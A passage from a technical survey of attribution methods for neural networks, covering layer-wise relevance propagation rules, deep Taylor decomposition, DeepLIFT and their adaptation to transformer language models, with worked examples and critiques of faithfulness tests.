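Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, started from a constraint rather than a rule. Every neuron has a relevance $R$, and the total must be the same at every layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

Here $j$ indexes the neurons of one layer, $i$ those of the layer below, and $p$ the pixels. This conservation constraint resembles completeness, except that the scores sum to the output itself rather than to its difference from a baseline.

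Conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out that a method could satisfy it by giving every pixel an equal share of the output, or by giving the whole output to the first pixel. The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal. The procedure is the same for all of them:

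1. Run the input through the network and store every activation $a_i$.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen output to its value, usually the logit, and that of the other outputs to 0.
3. For each connection to the layer below, compute the contribution $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$.
4. Divide each $R_j$ among the neurons that feed into $j$, and add up what each of them receives.
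5. Repeat down to the input, then compare the total with the output.

The z-rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions. With $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is the bias,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j.$$

In the small network, $h_1$ contributes 3 to the output and $h_2$ contributes −1, and these are also their relevances. The relevance of $h_1$ splits into 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute 2 and −1 to $h_2$, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Adding each input's relevances gives (−1, 3), the same as gradient times input.

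The z-rule has two practical problems. The bias absorbs a share $b_j / z_j$ of each neuron's relevance, so conservation holds only approximately in a network with biases. The scores can also become enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel and $z_j$ is close to zero. The epsilon rule limits their size by moving the denominator away from zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

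The cost is that some relevance leaks away at each layer, and neurons with a small $z_j$ lose the most.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive contributions $z_{ij}^+$ and negative contributions $z_{ij}^-$ separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Bach and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and a negative $\beta$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. The next table shows the results of all four rules on the small network. The epsilon row uses $\varepsilon = 1$, a large value that makes the leak easy to see. The alpha-beta row uses $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, except at $h_1$, where it uses the z-plus rule because there are no negative contributions to balance the positive ones.

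| Rule | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total for inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 3 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Epsilon | 2 | −0.67 | −0.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Alpha-beta | 4 | −2 | −2.67 | 4.67 | 2 |
| z-plus | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |

The z-plus rule attributes a third of the output to $x_1$, although raising $x_1$ lowers the output. Like guided backpropagation, it drops the path through $h_2$. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, group the two rules as "negative filtering" and argue that this filtering makes the heat maps resemble the input image. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related problem with the z-plus rule in deep networks, where the heat maps hardly depend on the last layers.

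### When LRP is just gradient times input

The z-rule matches gradient times input in any network built only from weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling. To see why, suppose that each neuron's relevance in one layer is its activation times its gradient, $R_j = a_j g_j$. An active ReLU passes its input on unchanged, so $a_j = z_j$, and the two cancel:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} \, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_{j \text{ active}} w_{ij} \, g_j = a_i g_i$$

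The last step is ordinary backpropagation. The relationship holds at the output, where the gradient is 1, so it holds at every layer below. Biases don't affect the result as long as $z_j$ includes them.

The match does not hold for the epsilon, alpha-beta and z-plus rules, or for other activation functions. For a tanh neuron with an input of 2, the gradient method multiplies the signal by the derivative, 0.07, while the z-rule multiplies it by the ratio of output to input, 0.48. The z-rule therefore passes much more of the signal through a saturated tanh neuron. Attention layers need their own rules because they multiply activations together.

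A developer who applies the z-rule to a ReLU network thus gets the same result as gradient times input, including its failure on saturated functions. Rules that differ from gradient times input require more choices. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) report in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that later guidance recommends different rules for different layers, such as z-plus in the convolutional layers and the z-rule in the fully connected layers at the top. They quote a 2019 overview by Montavon and others that also advises asking users which kind of explanation they understand best. This is sensible for designing a display, but it selects explanations for plausibility rather than faithfulness to the network.

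### Pixel flipping and word deletion

Bach and colleagues tested LRP on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and the researchers flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. They flipped the highest-scoring pixels first and tracked the network's prediction, then repeated the test with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero and with random pixels. Averaged over all ten digits, the prediction for the correct class fell quickly when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels and much more slowly when they flipped pixels with scores near zero.

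The test also showed that empty space can be important evidence. When Bach and colleagues flipped only high-scoring background pixels, a 3 turned into an 8, because the gaps on the left side of a 3 distinguish it from an 8. An explanation that highlighted only the pen strokes would have looked more natural but left out part of the network's evidence. The researchers therefore decided against judging heat maps by how well the maps cover the object. Negative scores were also informative. When the researchers scored the pixels of a 3 as evidence for or against an 8 and flipped those that counted against it, the network eventually classified the image as an 8.

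This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the network used ReLUs and the scores came from the z-rule, which made them equal to gradient times input up to a constant factor. Flipping a pixel changes its value by $-2x_i$, so the gradient predicts a change in the output of $-2x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, which is −2 times the pixel's score. The experiment shows that this linear prediction ranks the pixels well, but it did not test the alpha-beta or z-plus rules or compare LRP with another explanation method. For photographs, Bach and colleagues showed example heat maps, some from the alpha-beta rule. In one, a road surface counted as evidence for a tabby cat because it resembled the cat's fur.

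In *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017), Arras and colleagues adapted the test to text classifiers explained with LRP. They deleted words according to their relevance scores and classified the shortened documents again. Because LRP scores are signed, deleting the words that support a correct prediction should make the classifier less accurate, and deleting the words that count against the true class should improve its accuracy on documents it misclassified. One drawback is that a document with many missing words may be unlike anything in the training data.

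### Deep Taylor decomposition and its missing reference point

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by intuition. Montavon and colleagues tried to derive them from Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a given point by its value and slope there. They choose a root point $\tilde{x}$ where the output is zero, so that the slope has to account for the whole output:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

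Each term in the sum is the relevance of one pixel. The root point should be like the input but without the object, such as the same photograph with the building blurred out. Finding a good root point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so deep Taylor decomposition applies the approximation to one neuron at a time, working backward from the output.

Different root points lead to different rules. The nearest one gives the $w^2$-rule, which divides relevance by the squares of the weights:

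$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{k} w_{kj}^2} R_j$$

Montavon and colleagues recommend this rule when the inputs can take any value. For inputs that cannot be negative, such as the outputs of ReLUs, they derive the z-plus rule by searching a restricted set of points. For pixels with values between $l_i$ and $h_i$, they use the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$-rule, which replaces each $z_{ij}$ in the z-rule with $z_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$ and leaves out the bias.

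The neuron $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2)$ shows how much depends on the root point. At (1, 2) its value is 1, and each of the following points reduces it to zero:

| Root point | Matching rule | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | z | 2 | −1 |
| (0.53, 2.12) | $w^2$ | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| (0.5, 2) | z-plus | 1 | 0 |

All three divisions add up to 1, but they differ in whether $x_2$ counts against the neuron, for it or not at all. Montavon and colleagues prefer rules that never produce negative scores. They acknowledge that this assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence, which does not hold for the small network because $h_2$ counts against its output.

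In one of their experiments, a network with a single hidden layer had to detect a target digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The heat maps placed most of the relevance on the target digit, as did the gradient's heat maps. The quantitative part checked that the scores were positive and added up to the output. The rules guarantee both for such a network, so passing is not evidence of faithfulness.

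Sixt and Landgraf found that the theory does not fully determine the root points. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root point. With a root point of zero, this is gradient times input again. If the root points move with the input, the way they move affects the relevance in the layers below, so someone who chose them freely could justify any explanation.

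They also found that the usual rules break a condition of the theorem. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions where its gradient is constant, and the approximation is exact only if the root point and the input lie in the same region. In a three-layer network with random weights, every rule they tested put some root points in a different region from the input. Some of these points gave the same output as the input, so they could not explain that output.

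A tiny untrained network is enough for a counterexample, but it cannot show how often the problem occurs in practice. The critique removes the theory as a reason to trust heat maps from these rules, though it does not prove that every such map is wrong. The case for the z-plus rule therefore has to depend on experiments. Sixt and Landgraf report that many later papers had relied on the rule's apparently solid mathematical foundation.

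### DeepLIFT and finite differences

DeepLIFT deals with saturation by comparing the network's activations on the input with those on a reference input, which plays the part of a baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues write $\Delta t$ for the difference between a neuron's activation on the input and on the reference. They require the contributions of the inputs to satisfy completeness. In place of a derivative, each connection has a multiplier $m$, the contribution to the neuron above divided by the difference in the neuron below:

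- For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight, $m = w$.
- For a ReLU or another function of a single input $u$ with output $v$, the Rescale rule sets $m = \Delta v / \Delta u$.
- Multipliers combine across layers like derivatives, by multiplying along each path and adding over the paths.

The contribution of an input is its total multiplier times its difference from the reference. In the saturation example, let $u = 1 - x$ and $v = \text{ReLU}(u)$, so the output is $1 - v$. When $x$ goes from its reference value of 0 to its actual value of 2, $u$ falls from 1 to −1 and $v$ falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier of the ReLU is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The two weighted sums each have a multiplier of −1, so the total multiplier is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. The contribution of $x$ is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1. Integrated gradients gives the same result, but DeepLIFT needs only a single backward pass.

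Finite differences also avoid sudden jumps in the contribution scores. For a neuron that computes ReLU($x$ − 10), gradient times input is 0 just below $x = 10$. At $x = 10.01$, it gives $x$ a score of 10.01 and the bias a score of −10, although the neuron's output is only 0.01. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 gives $x$ a contribution of 0.01.

The Rescale rule has a weakness when inputs cancel each other. In the small network with a reference of (0, 0), it gives (−1, 3), like the z-rule. But the effect of $x_1$ depends on $x_2$. If $x_2$ is 0, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. If $x_2$ is 2, the same change leaves the output at 2. The RevealCancel rule takes such dependence into account by splitting the change in a neuron's input into a positive part $\Delta u^+$ and a negative part $\Delta u^-$. It then averages the effect of the positive part with and without the negative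 part. For a function $g$ and a reference value $u^0$,

$$\Delta v^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[g(u^0 + \Delta u^+) - g(u^0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[g(u^0 + \Delta u^+ + \Delta u^-) - g(u^0 + \Delta u^-)\right],$$

and the formula for $\Delta v^-$ swaps the plus and minus signs in the superscripts. At $h_2$, the positive part is 2 and the negative part is −1, so $\Delta v^+$ is 1.5 and $\Delta v^-$ is −0.5. The final contributions are (−0.5, 2.5). The −0.5 for $x_1$ is exactly the average of its two effects on the output, −1 and 0. In larger networks the rule only approximates this kind of average, because it works neuron by neuron. For the same reason, its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

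As with integrated gradients, users have to choose a reference. Shrikumar and colleagues used a blank image for digits. For DNA, they used the typical frequencies of the four letters or averaged the scores over several shuffled copies of the sequence. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes DeepSHAP, which also averages DeepLIFT over several references. Shrikumar and colleagues also recommend explaining the logit rather than the probability, and subtracting the average contribution to all classes so that an input that raises every logit equally gets a score of zero.

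The DeepLIFT paper tested the method on images of digits with a variant of pixel flipping. For an image of an 8, for example, the test scored every pixel for the class 8 and for a target class such as 3 or 6. It then erased up to 20% of the pixels, starting with those that most favoured 8 over the target, and measured the change in the log-odds between the two classes. Over 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule changed the prediction more than integrated gradients, gradient times input or guided backpropagation. DeepLIFT did worse with the Rescale rule than with RevealCancel. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was rare in this network, so the experiment is a weak test of how well DeepLIFT handles saturation, the problem it was meant to solve.

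The comparison is also somewhat unfair to guided backpropagation. Erasing a pixel sets it to zero, which is already the value of the background. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and gradient times input all score background pixels at zero, but guided backpropagation can rank them highly, in which case some of its limited number of erasures change nothing.

The second experiment used simulated DNA, so the researchers knew which parts of each sequence determined the labels. They inserted short patterns, called GATA1 and TAL1, into random sequences of 200 letters. They trained a network with three outputs, one for each pattern and one for sequences that contained both. Guided backpropagation times input gave TAL1 credit for the GATA1 output, although TAL1 was irrelevant to that output. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule sometimes gave TAL1 no credit,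 or a negative score, for the output that required both patterns. RevealCancel corrected this, but using it in every layer added noise, so the researchers kept the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers. This experiment is stronger evidence than the digit test because the design of the data determined the right answer, but this holds only if the network learned the intended patterns.

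## Applying attribution to transformers and generated text

LRP and DeepLIFT give each pixel of a greyscale digit a single score, because the pixel is a single number. A token enters a language model as an embedding with hundreds or thousands of entries, each of which gets its own score, so a developer has to combine the scores before drawing a heat map over words. Almost all current language models are transformers, which multiply activations by one another, and the older propagation rules do not account for this multiplication. Language models also generate text one token at a time, so each output depends on earlier outputs as well as on the prompt.

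### One score per token

Suppose gradient times input gives the following scores to three tokens whose embeddings have three entries each:

| Token | Entry scores | Sum | Norm | Sum of positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 1, 1, 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| "plot" | 4, −4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| "slow" | −2, −1, 0 | −3 | 2.2 | 0 |

Summing the scores ranks "great" as the strongest support for the prediction and shows that "slow" counts against it. Taking the norm (the square root of the summed squares) ranks "plot" first and doesn't show that "slow" counts against the prediction. Adding only the positive scores also ranks "plot" first and makes "slow" look irrelevant.

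The sum is usually the right choice for measuring contribution. For gradient times input, the sum is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. For integrated gradients, it is the only one of the three options that preserves completeness. Some developers instead take the norm of the gradient without multiplying it by the embedding. This norm measures how fast the output could change if the embedding moved in the most effective direction, though that direction may not lead towards any real token.

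Scoring a sentence also requires choosing between the sum and the average of its token scores. If one token in a twelve-token sentence scores 6 and the rest score 0, the sum is 6 and the average is 0.5. A two-token sentence with scores of 1 and 1 has a lower sum, 2, but a higher average, 1.

### Why zero embeddings are a doubtful baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended all-zero embeddings as the baseline for text, because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. This argument is weaker for transformers. Many of them, including the Llama models, normalize each token's vector before the first attention layer by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. For example, (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.85, 1.13), so a shorter embedding doesn't send a weaker signal into that layer. Along the straight line from zero to the real embedding, the layer's input changes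 mostly near the start, so evenly spaced integration steps can miss much of the change. Models like BERT also add a position vector to each word embedding, so zeroing the word embedding still leaves the position vector.

Recent work often uses the end-of-sequence token as the baseline instead. It is at least a real token, but a prompt full of these tokens is also unlike ordinary text. The attributions then explain how the output differs from the model's output for that prompt.

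### Why attention and normalization break the older rules

In an attention layer, each token has a query, a key and a value vector. The layer compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can read, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors:

$$O = AV, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

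*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and layer normalization as the main causes of unreliable explanations in these networks. The older rules fail at three points:

- Normalization gives the same result for a vector and for twice that vector, so its derivative along the vector is zero. Gradient times input therefore adds up to almost nothing there, and a rule based on the derivative loses nearly all the relevance.
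- In the product $AV$, both factors depend on the input. If we apply the epsilon rule to the values with the weights held fixed, and then to the weights with the values held fixed, each factor receives the full relevance and the total doubles.
- A softmax over $N$ inputs returns $1/N$ for each one even when all the inputs are zero. A rule that insists on returning all the relevance can assign some to an input of zero, and the next step down then divides by that zero.

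In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) show the softmax failure on Llama 2. They asked the model to find in a text how high a 1922 Everest expedition climbed. With two older softmax rules, the scores reached $10^{15}$ and the heat maps looked like random noise.

*XAI for Transformers* avoids these failures by treating the attention weights and the normalizing divisor as constants. The method, known as CP-LRP, sends relevance only through the values. It is stable, but it assigns no relevance to a token for directing the model's attention to another token.

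### AttnLRP step by step

AttnLRP keeps the constant divisor but sends relevance through the attention weights too:

1. Run the text through the model and set the relevance of the chosen output token to its logit.
2. At linear layers, use the epsilon rule. At activation functions, pass all the relevance to the single input.
3. At normalization layers, pass the relevance on unchanged.
4. At $O = AV$, divide the relevance among the terms $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ in proportion to their values. Give half of each term's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value.
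5. At a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, pass down $R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \left( R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_k R_k^{\text{out}} \right)$.
6. At $QK^\top$, divide the relevance between queries and keys in the same way as in step 4.
7. At the embeddings, add up the scores within each token.

Suppose a token attends to two others, with softmax inputs of 2 and 0 and values of 3 and 1. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 2.64 + 0.12 = 2.76. The weights and the values each receive half of this, or 1.38. The softmax rule passes 0.21 of the weights' 1.38 to the first input and nothing to the second. The remaining 1.17 stays in a bias term, so the token scores need not add up to the logit. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because the softmax output is nonzero even when all its inputs are zero.

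The procedure needs no special backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements it as the input times a gradient with altered derivatives at a few operations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the computation graph that the software already records for backpropagation, so developers don't have to write new code for each architecture. Older code needs checking because early implementations left out the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

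Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on several models. The first two columns below show the average difference in the logit between deleting the lowest-ranked tokens first and deleting the highest-ranked tokens first. The last column shows the share of questions for which the top-ranked token was within the annotated answer.

| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions |
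|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

The comparison is probably unfair to integrated gradients, which ran with only 20 steps. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Llama and Mistral needed around 500 steps. The question-answering column measures plausibility, as Achtibat and colleagues say, but it still helps show where the improvement over CP-LRP comes from. Mixtral uses another softmax to route each token to a few of its feed-forward blocks. Changing only the attention rules raised the score from 0.50 to 0.70, and also changing the rules in the feed-forward blocks and the routing raised it to 0.96, so more than half the gain came from outside attention.

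### The order of multiplication matters

Under the halving rule, an input's score can depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives an output of 24. If the program computes $(x_1 x_2) x_3$, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. In either order, setting any one input to zero reduces the output to zero.

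They confirmed the effect with two digit classifiers that shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79, compared with exactly 1 for integrated gradients. Despite this consistency, integrated gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in the output when a single input is removed. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out scores was close to zero.

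Tests on BERT leave it unclear whether CP-LRP, which skips the softmax, is more faithful than AttnLRP. On short film reviews, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, against 0.22 for AttnLRP, but on longer reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. When words were deleted cumulatively, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and CP-LRP slightly better on the long ones. Leave-one-out is itself unreliable on long reviews. Its own ranking scored 3.14 on the cumulative test, about half as much as either LRP method, probably because long reviews repeat themselves and no single word matters much. A developer can run both LRP methods with little extra computation.

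### Relevance that leaks into positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about position. Some add a position vector $P_i$ to each embedding $E_i$. Others use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, or ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to distance.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, prove that ignoring positional encodings breaks conservation. When position vectors are added to word embeddings, the first layer receives $E_i + P_i$, and the relevance of that sum is divided between the two. A heat map that shows only the word's share therefore leaves out the position's share. For example, if one entry has $E = 3$, $P = 1$ and a relevance of 8, the word gets 6 and the position gets 2. In three sizes of an image transformer, positions accounted for between 9% and 22% of the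 relevance.

Existing LRP rules can miss the effect of positional encodings applied inside attention. In one tiny model with ALiBi, the query, key and value weights are all zero, and the output comes from a bias in the value layer. The output depends only on position, yet these rules give every token a score of zero.

Their repair, Positional-Aware LRP (PA-LRP), treats each input as a token together with its positions:

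- For added position vectors, the epsilon rule for sums gives the position $P_i R_i / (P_i + E_i + \varepsilon)$, where $R_i$ is the relevance of the sum.
- For rotary encoding, the rotation counts as a factor in a product and takes half the relevance of the rotated queries and keys.
- For ALiBi, the same rule for sums separates the distance term from the attention score and then divides it between the two positions.

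Each attention layer that encodes position has its own positional score. The method then adds up the positive parts of a token's word and position scores across all layers. This discards all evidence against the prediction, and the totals no longer add up to the output, even though the repair was meant to restore conservation.

The reported gains over AttnLRP are mostly small. On Llama 2 fine-tuned for film reviews, one deletion measure rose from 0.779 to 0.796, and an error measure fell by 14.5%. On Llama 3, the deletion measure rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for next-token prediction. The paper also claims an error reduction of 51.41% on the small model Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure matches the result for a variant that uses only position scores. The full method reduced the error by 39% and did slightly worse than AttnLRP on a second version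 of the test.

How the method adds up its scores seems to matter as much as the positions. Without the separate positive-only totals for each layer, the deletion measure on Llama 2 fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's score. The proof that relevance leaks is sound, but these experiments don't show that recovering positional relevance by itself makes the explanations more faithful.

### Explaining one generated token, then a span

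Backpropagation-based methods can explain generated text one token at a time, because at each step a language model classifies the text so far into one of the tokens in its vocabulary. A developer can pick a generated token, start the backward pass from its logit, and score every earlier token, including those the model wrote itself. Lyu and colleagues are therefore only partly right that these methods do not suit text generation because they were designed for a single output such as a class. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) also uses gradients to explain the whole distribution over next tokens, or how uncertain the model is. On a deletion test, attributions for these two targets beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

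For a span of several tokens, the developer adds up the targets. Achtibat and colleagues add the heat maps for each token in an answer, starting from the logits. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the log-probability of the whole span:

$$F = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. The two targets weight tokens differently. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1 - p$. If the model generates "Martha" as "Mar" with probability 0.6 and then "tha" with probability 0.999, the derivatives are 0.4 and 0.001, so the predictable ending gets almost no weight. A sum of logits gives both tokens a weight of 1. The log-probability is therefore usually better for finding what determined the content of an answer.

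Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over several steps instead of generating it from left to right. Aswal and Hudelot (2026) extend integrated gradients to these models in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*. They trace how the model's answer gradually becomes fixed.

### Following a chain of generated tokens

A more serious problem arises when a model reasons in writing before it answers. In one test question, the model has to find a film director, Martha Coolidge, and count the letters between the first and last letters of her first name. By the time it writes "4", it can read the name from its own earlier sentence, so a direct attribution may give little credit to the prompt sentence that names her.

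Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE:

1. Use any attribution method to score all earlier tokens for each generated token.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and scale the scores for each generated token so that they add up to 1. The scaled scores form a matrix $A$, with one row for each token.
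3. Add up the influence along all paths, $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$.
4. Read off the prompt's share for the chosen output.

Suppose the first generated sentence gets 0.9 of its influence from prompt sentence 1 and 0.1 from prompt sentence 2. The answer gets 0.1 from prompt sentence 1, 0.3 from prompt sentence 2 and 0.6 from the generated sentence. Direct attribution ranks prompt sentence 2 first, by 0.3 to 0.1. CAGE reverses the ranking, giving prompt sentence 1 a total of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and prompt sentence 2 a total of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

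Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution using five attribution methods on two models and two datasets, one of which contains the question about Martha. They deleted prompt sentences in order of score and summarized the fall in the output's probability with two related measures. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, and in all 40 on a set of maths problems, by 16%. The abstract's figure of 40% comes from a separate test, which inserts sentences that read "Unrelated sentence." into maths problems. An explanation should spread its scores evenly over the original sentences and ignore the inserted ones. CAGE did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons on this test.

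The 40 wins are not independent, because the measures and examples overlap. The gains also depend on the underlying method. In the first set of comparisons, they average about 7% for integrated gradients and 18% for perturbation, which replaces a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and records the drop in probability. On a larger model with 14 billion weights, the gain for attention multiplied by integrated gradients almost vanished. The score was 0.332 with CAGE and 0.335 without it (lower is better). Integrated gradients with CAGE did worse than perturbation without it in six of eight comparisons, but perturbation has an advantage in this test, which also replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens.

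These results show that following the chain gives a better ranking of prompt sentences by the effect of deleting them, but not that the links between generated sentences are right, because the test deletes only prompt sentences. To check a link, a developer could change the intermediate sentence, for example by replacing "Martha" with another name, and see whether the answer changes to match. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a reading of the model's internal computation. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which hides any sentence that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz report that keeping negative scores made the totals unstable.

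Tracing influence back through conversations helps for a similar reason. *Tokengeist* (2026) repeats the attribution from one turn to the turn before it. On one benchmark, this raised the share of true source turns found from 18% to 87% with two attention-based scoring methods. But it also raised the share from 39.8% to 76.5% with a method that only compares the meaning of texts, without using the model's internals. Finding the right source helps someone check a claim, but it isn't evidence that the explanation reflects the model's computation.

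### Dividing a measured change

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the measured effect of deleting tokens. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with the tokens of interest replaced by end-of-sequence tokens, keeping the response the same. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens, using finite differences instead of derivatives, much as DeepLIFT does.

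When both factors of a product change, each factor's contribution is its own change multiplied by the average of the other factor's old and new values. If an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and its value from 1 to 3, their product rises from 0.2 to 2.4. The weight contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the value contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1, for a total of 2.2. Accounting for the full change in this way at every operation makes the signed token scores add up to the measured change, so users can add the scores within a name or a passage.

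On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best score on one deletion measure in 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. On a set of multi-step questions like the one about Martha, it scored 0.070, compared with 0.286 for AttnLRP and 0.249 for perturbation (lower is better). AttnLRP's 2024 lead on short outputs therefore did not hold for these long responses. The deletion test suits DeltaTrace particularly well because the method divides up the effect of masking on the same response. DeltaTrace explains what supported the words the model wrote, but not what the model would have written from a different prompt.

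Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give another reason for caution about such rankings. Some newer deletion tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score, so they favour methods that give high scores to everything. Huang and Chan corrected for this bias and tested their own method, which combines gradients with attention at each generation step. It did well at finding words whose removal changes the output, but no method was consistently best at finding words sufficient to preserve the output.

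A more direct check is to change the relevance and see how the model responds. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used AttnLRP on models that answer questions about images and audio. Wrong answers tended to coincide with low relevance for the image or audio. Allouche and Keshet then adjusted the model's keys and values during generation to raise that relevance. On questions about whether an object appears in a photograph, one model's accuracy rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. This suggests that the scores track something the model uses, although the adjustment could also have helped in ways the scores do not capture.

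### What it costs on large models

AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass. To save memory, a developer can recompute activations instead of storing them. This adds a second forward pass, but memory then grows only with the square root of the number of layers. Deleting tokens one at a time needs hardly any extra memory, but it takes one forward pass per token, or 1,000 passes for a 1,000-token prompt. A token-level CAGE graph requires scoring all earlier tokens for each generated token. For a 500-token response, this takes 500 backward passes with gradient times input, 10,000 with 20-step integrated gradients and 250,000 with 500 steps. This is one reason Walker and Ewetz work with sentences instead of tokens.

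DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole response. It processes attention in small blocks, so its additional memory grows linearly with the length of the text, though the arithmetic in attention still grows with the square of the length. Methods that use second derivatives need more resources. For 1,000 inputs of 1,024 tokens on Phi-3, a model with 14 billion weights, *HETA* reports a runtime of 520 seconds and peak memory of 47 gigabytes. An approximate version took 275 seconds and 30.2 gigabytes, and its score on a deletion test fell only from 0.60 to 0.57.

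## Attributing a prediction to features inside the model

Backpropagation computes a derivative for the activations in every layer, and a developer can use any of these derivatives to explain a prediction. In practice, developers usually use gradient and propagation methods only to score each pixel or token. Lyu and colleagues object that such scores never reach higher-level concepts, which is true of this usual practice but not of backpropagation itself. For example, a heat map can highlight the word "not", but it can't show whether the classifier represents negation.

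### The derivative along a concept

Let $h$ be the vector of activations at one layer and $g_c(h)$ the logit of class $c$ as a function of it. If a direction $v$ in that layer stands for a concept, the derivative along $v$ is

$$S = \nabla_h g_c(h) \cdot v.$$

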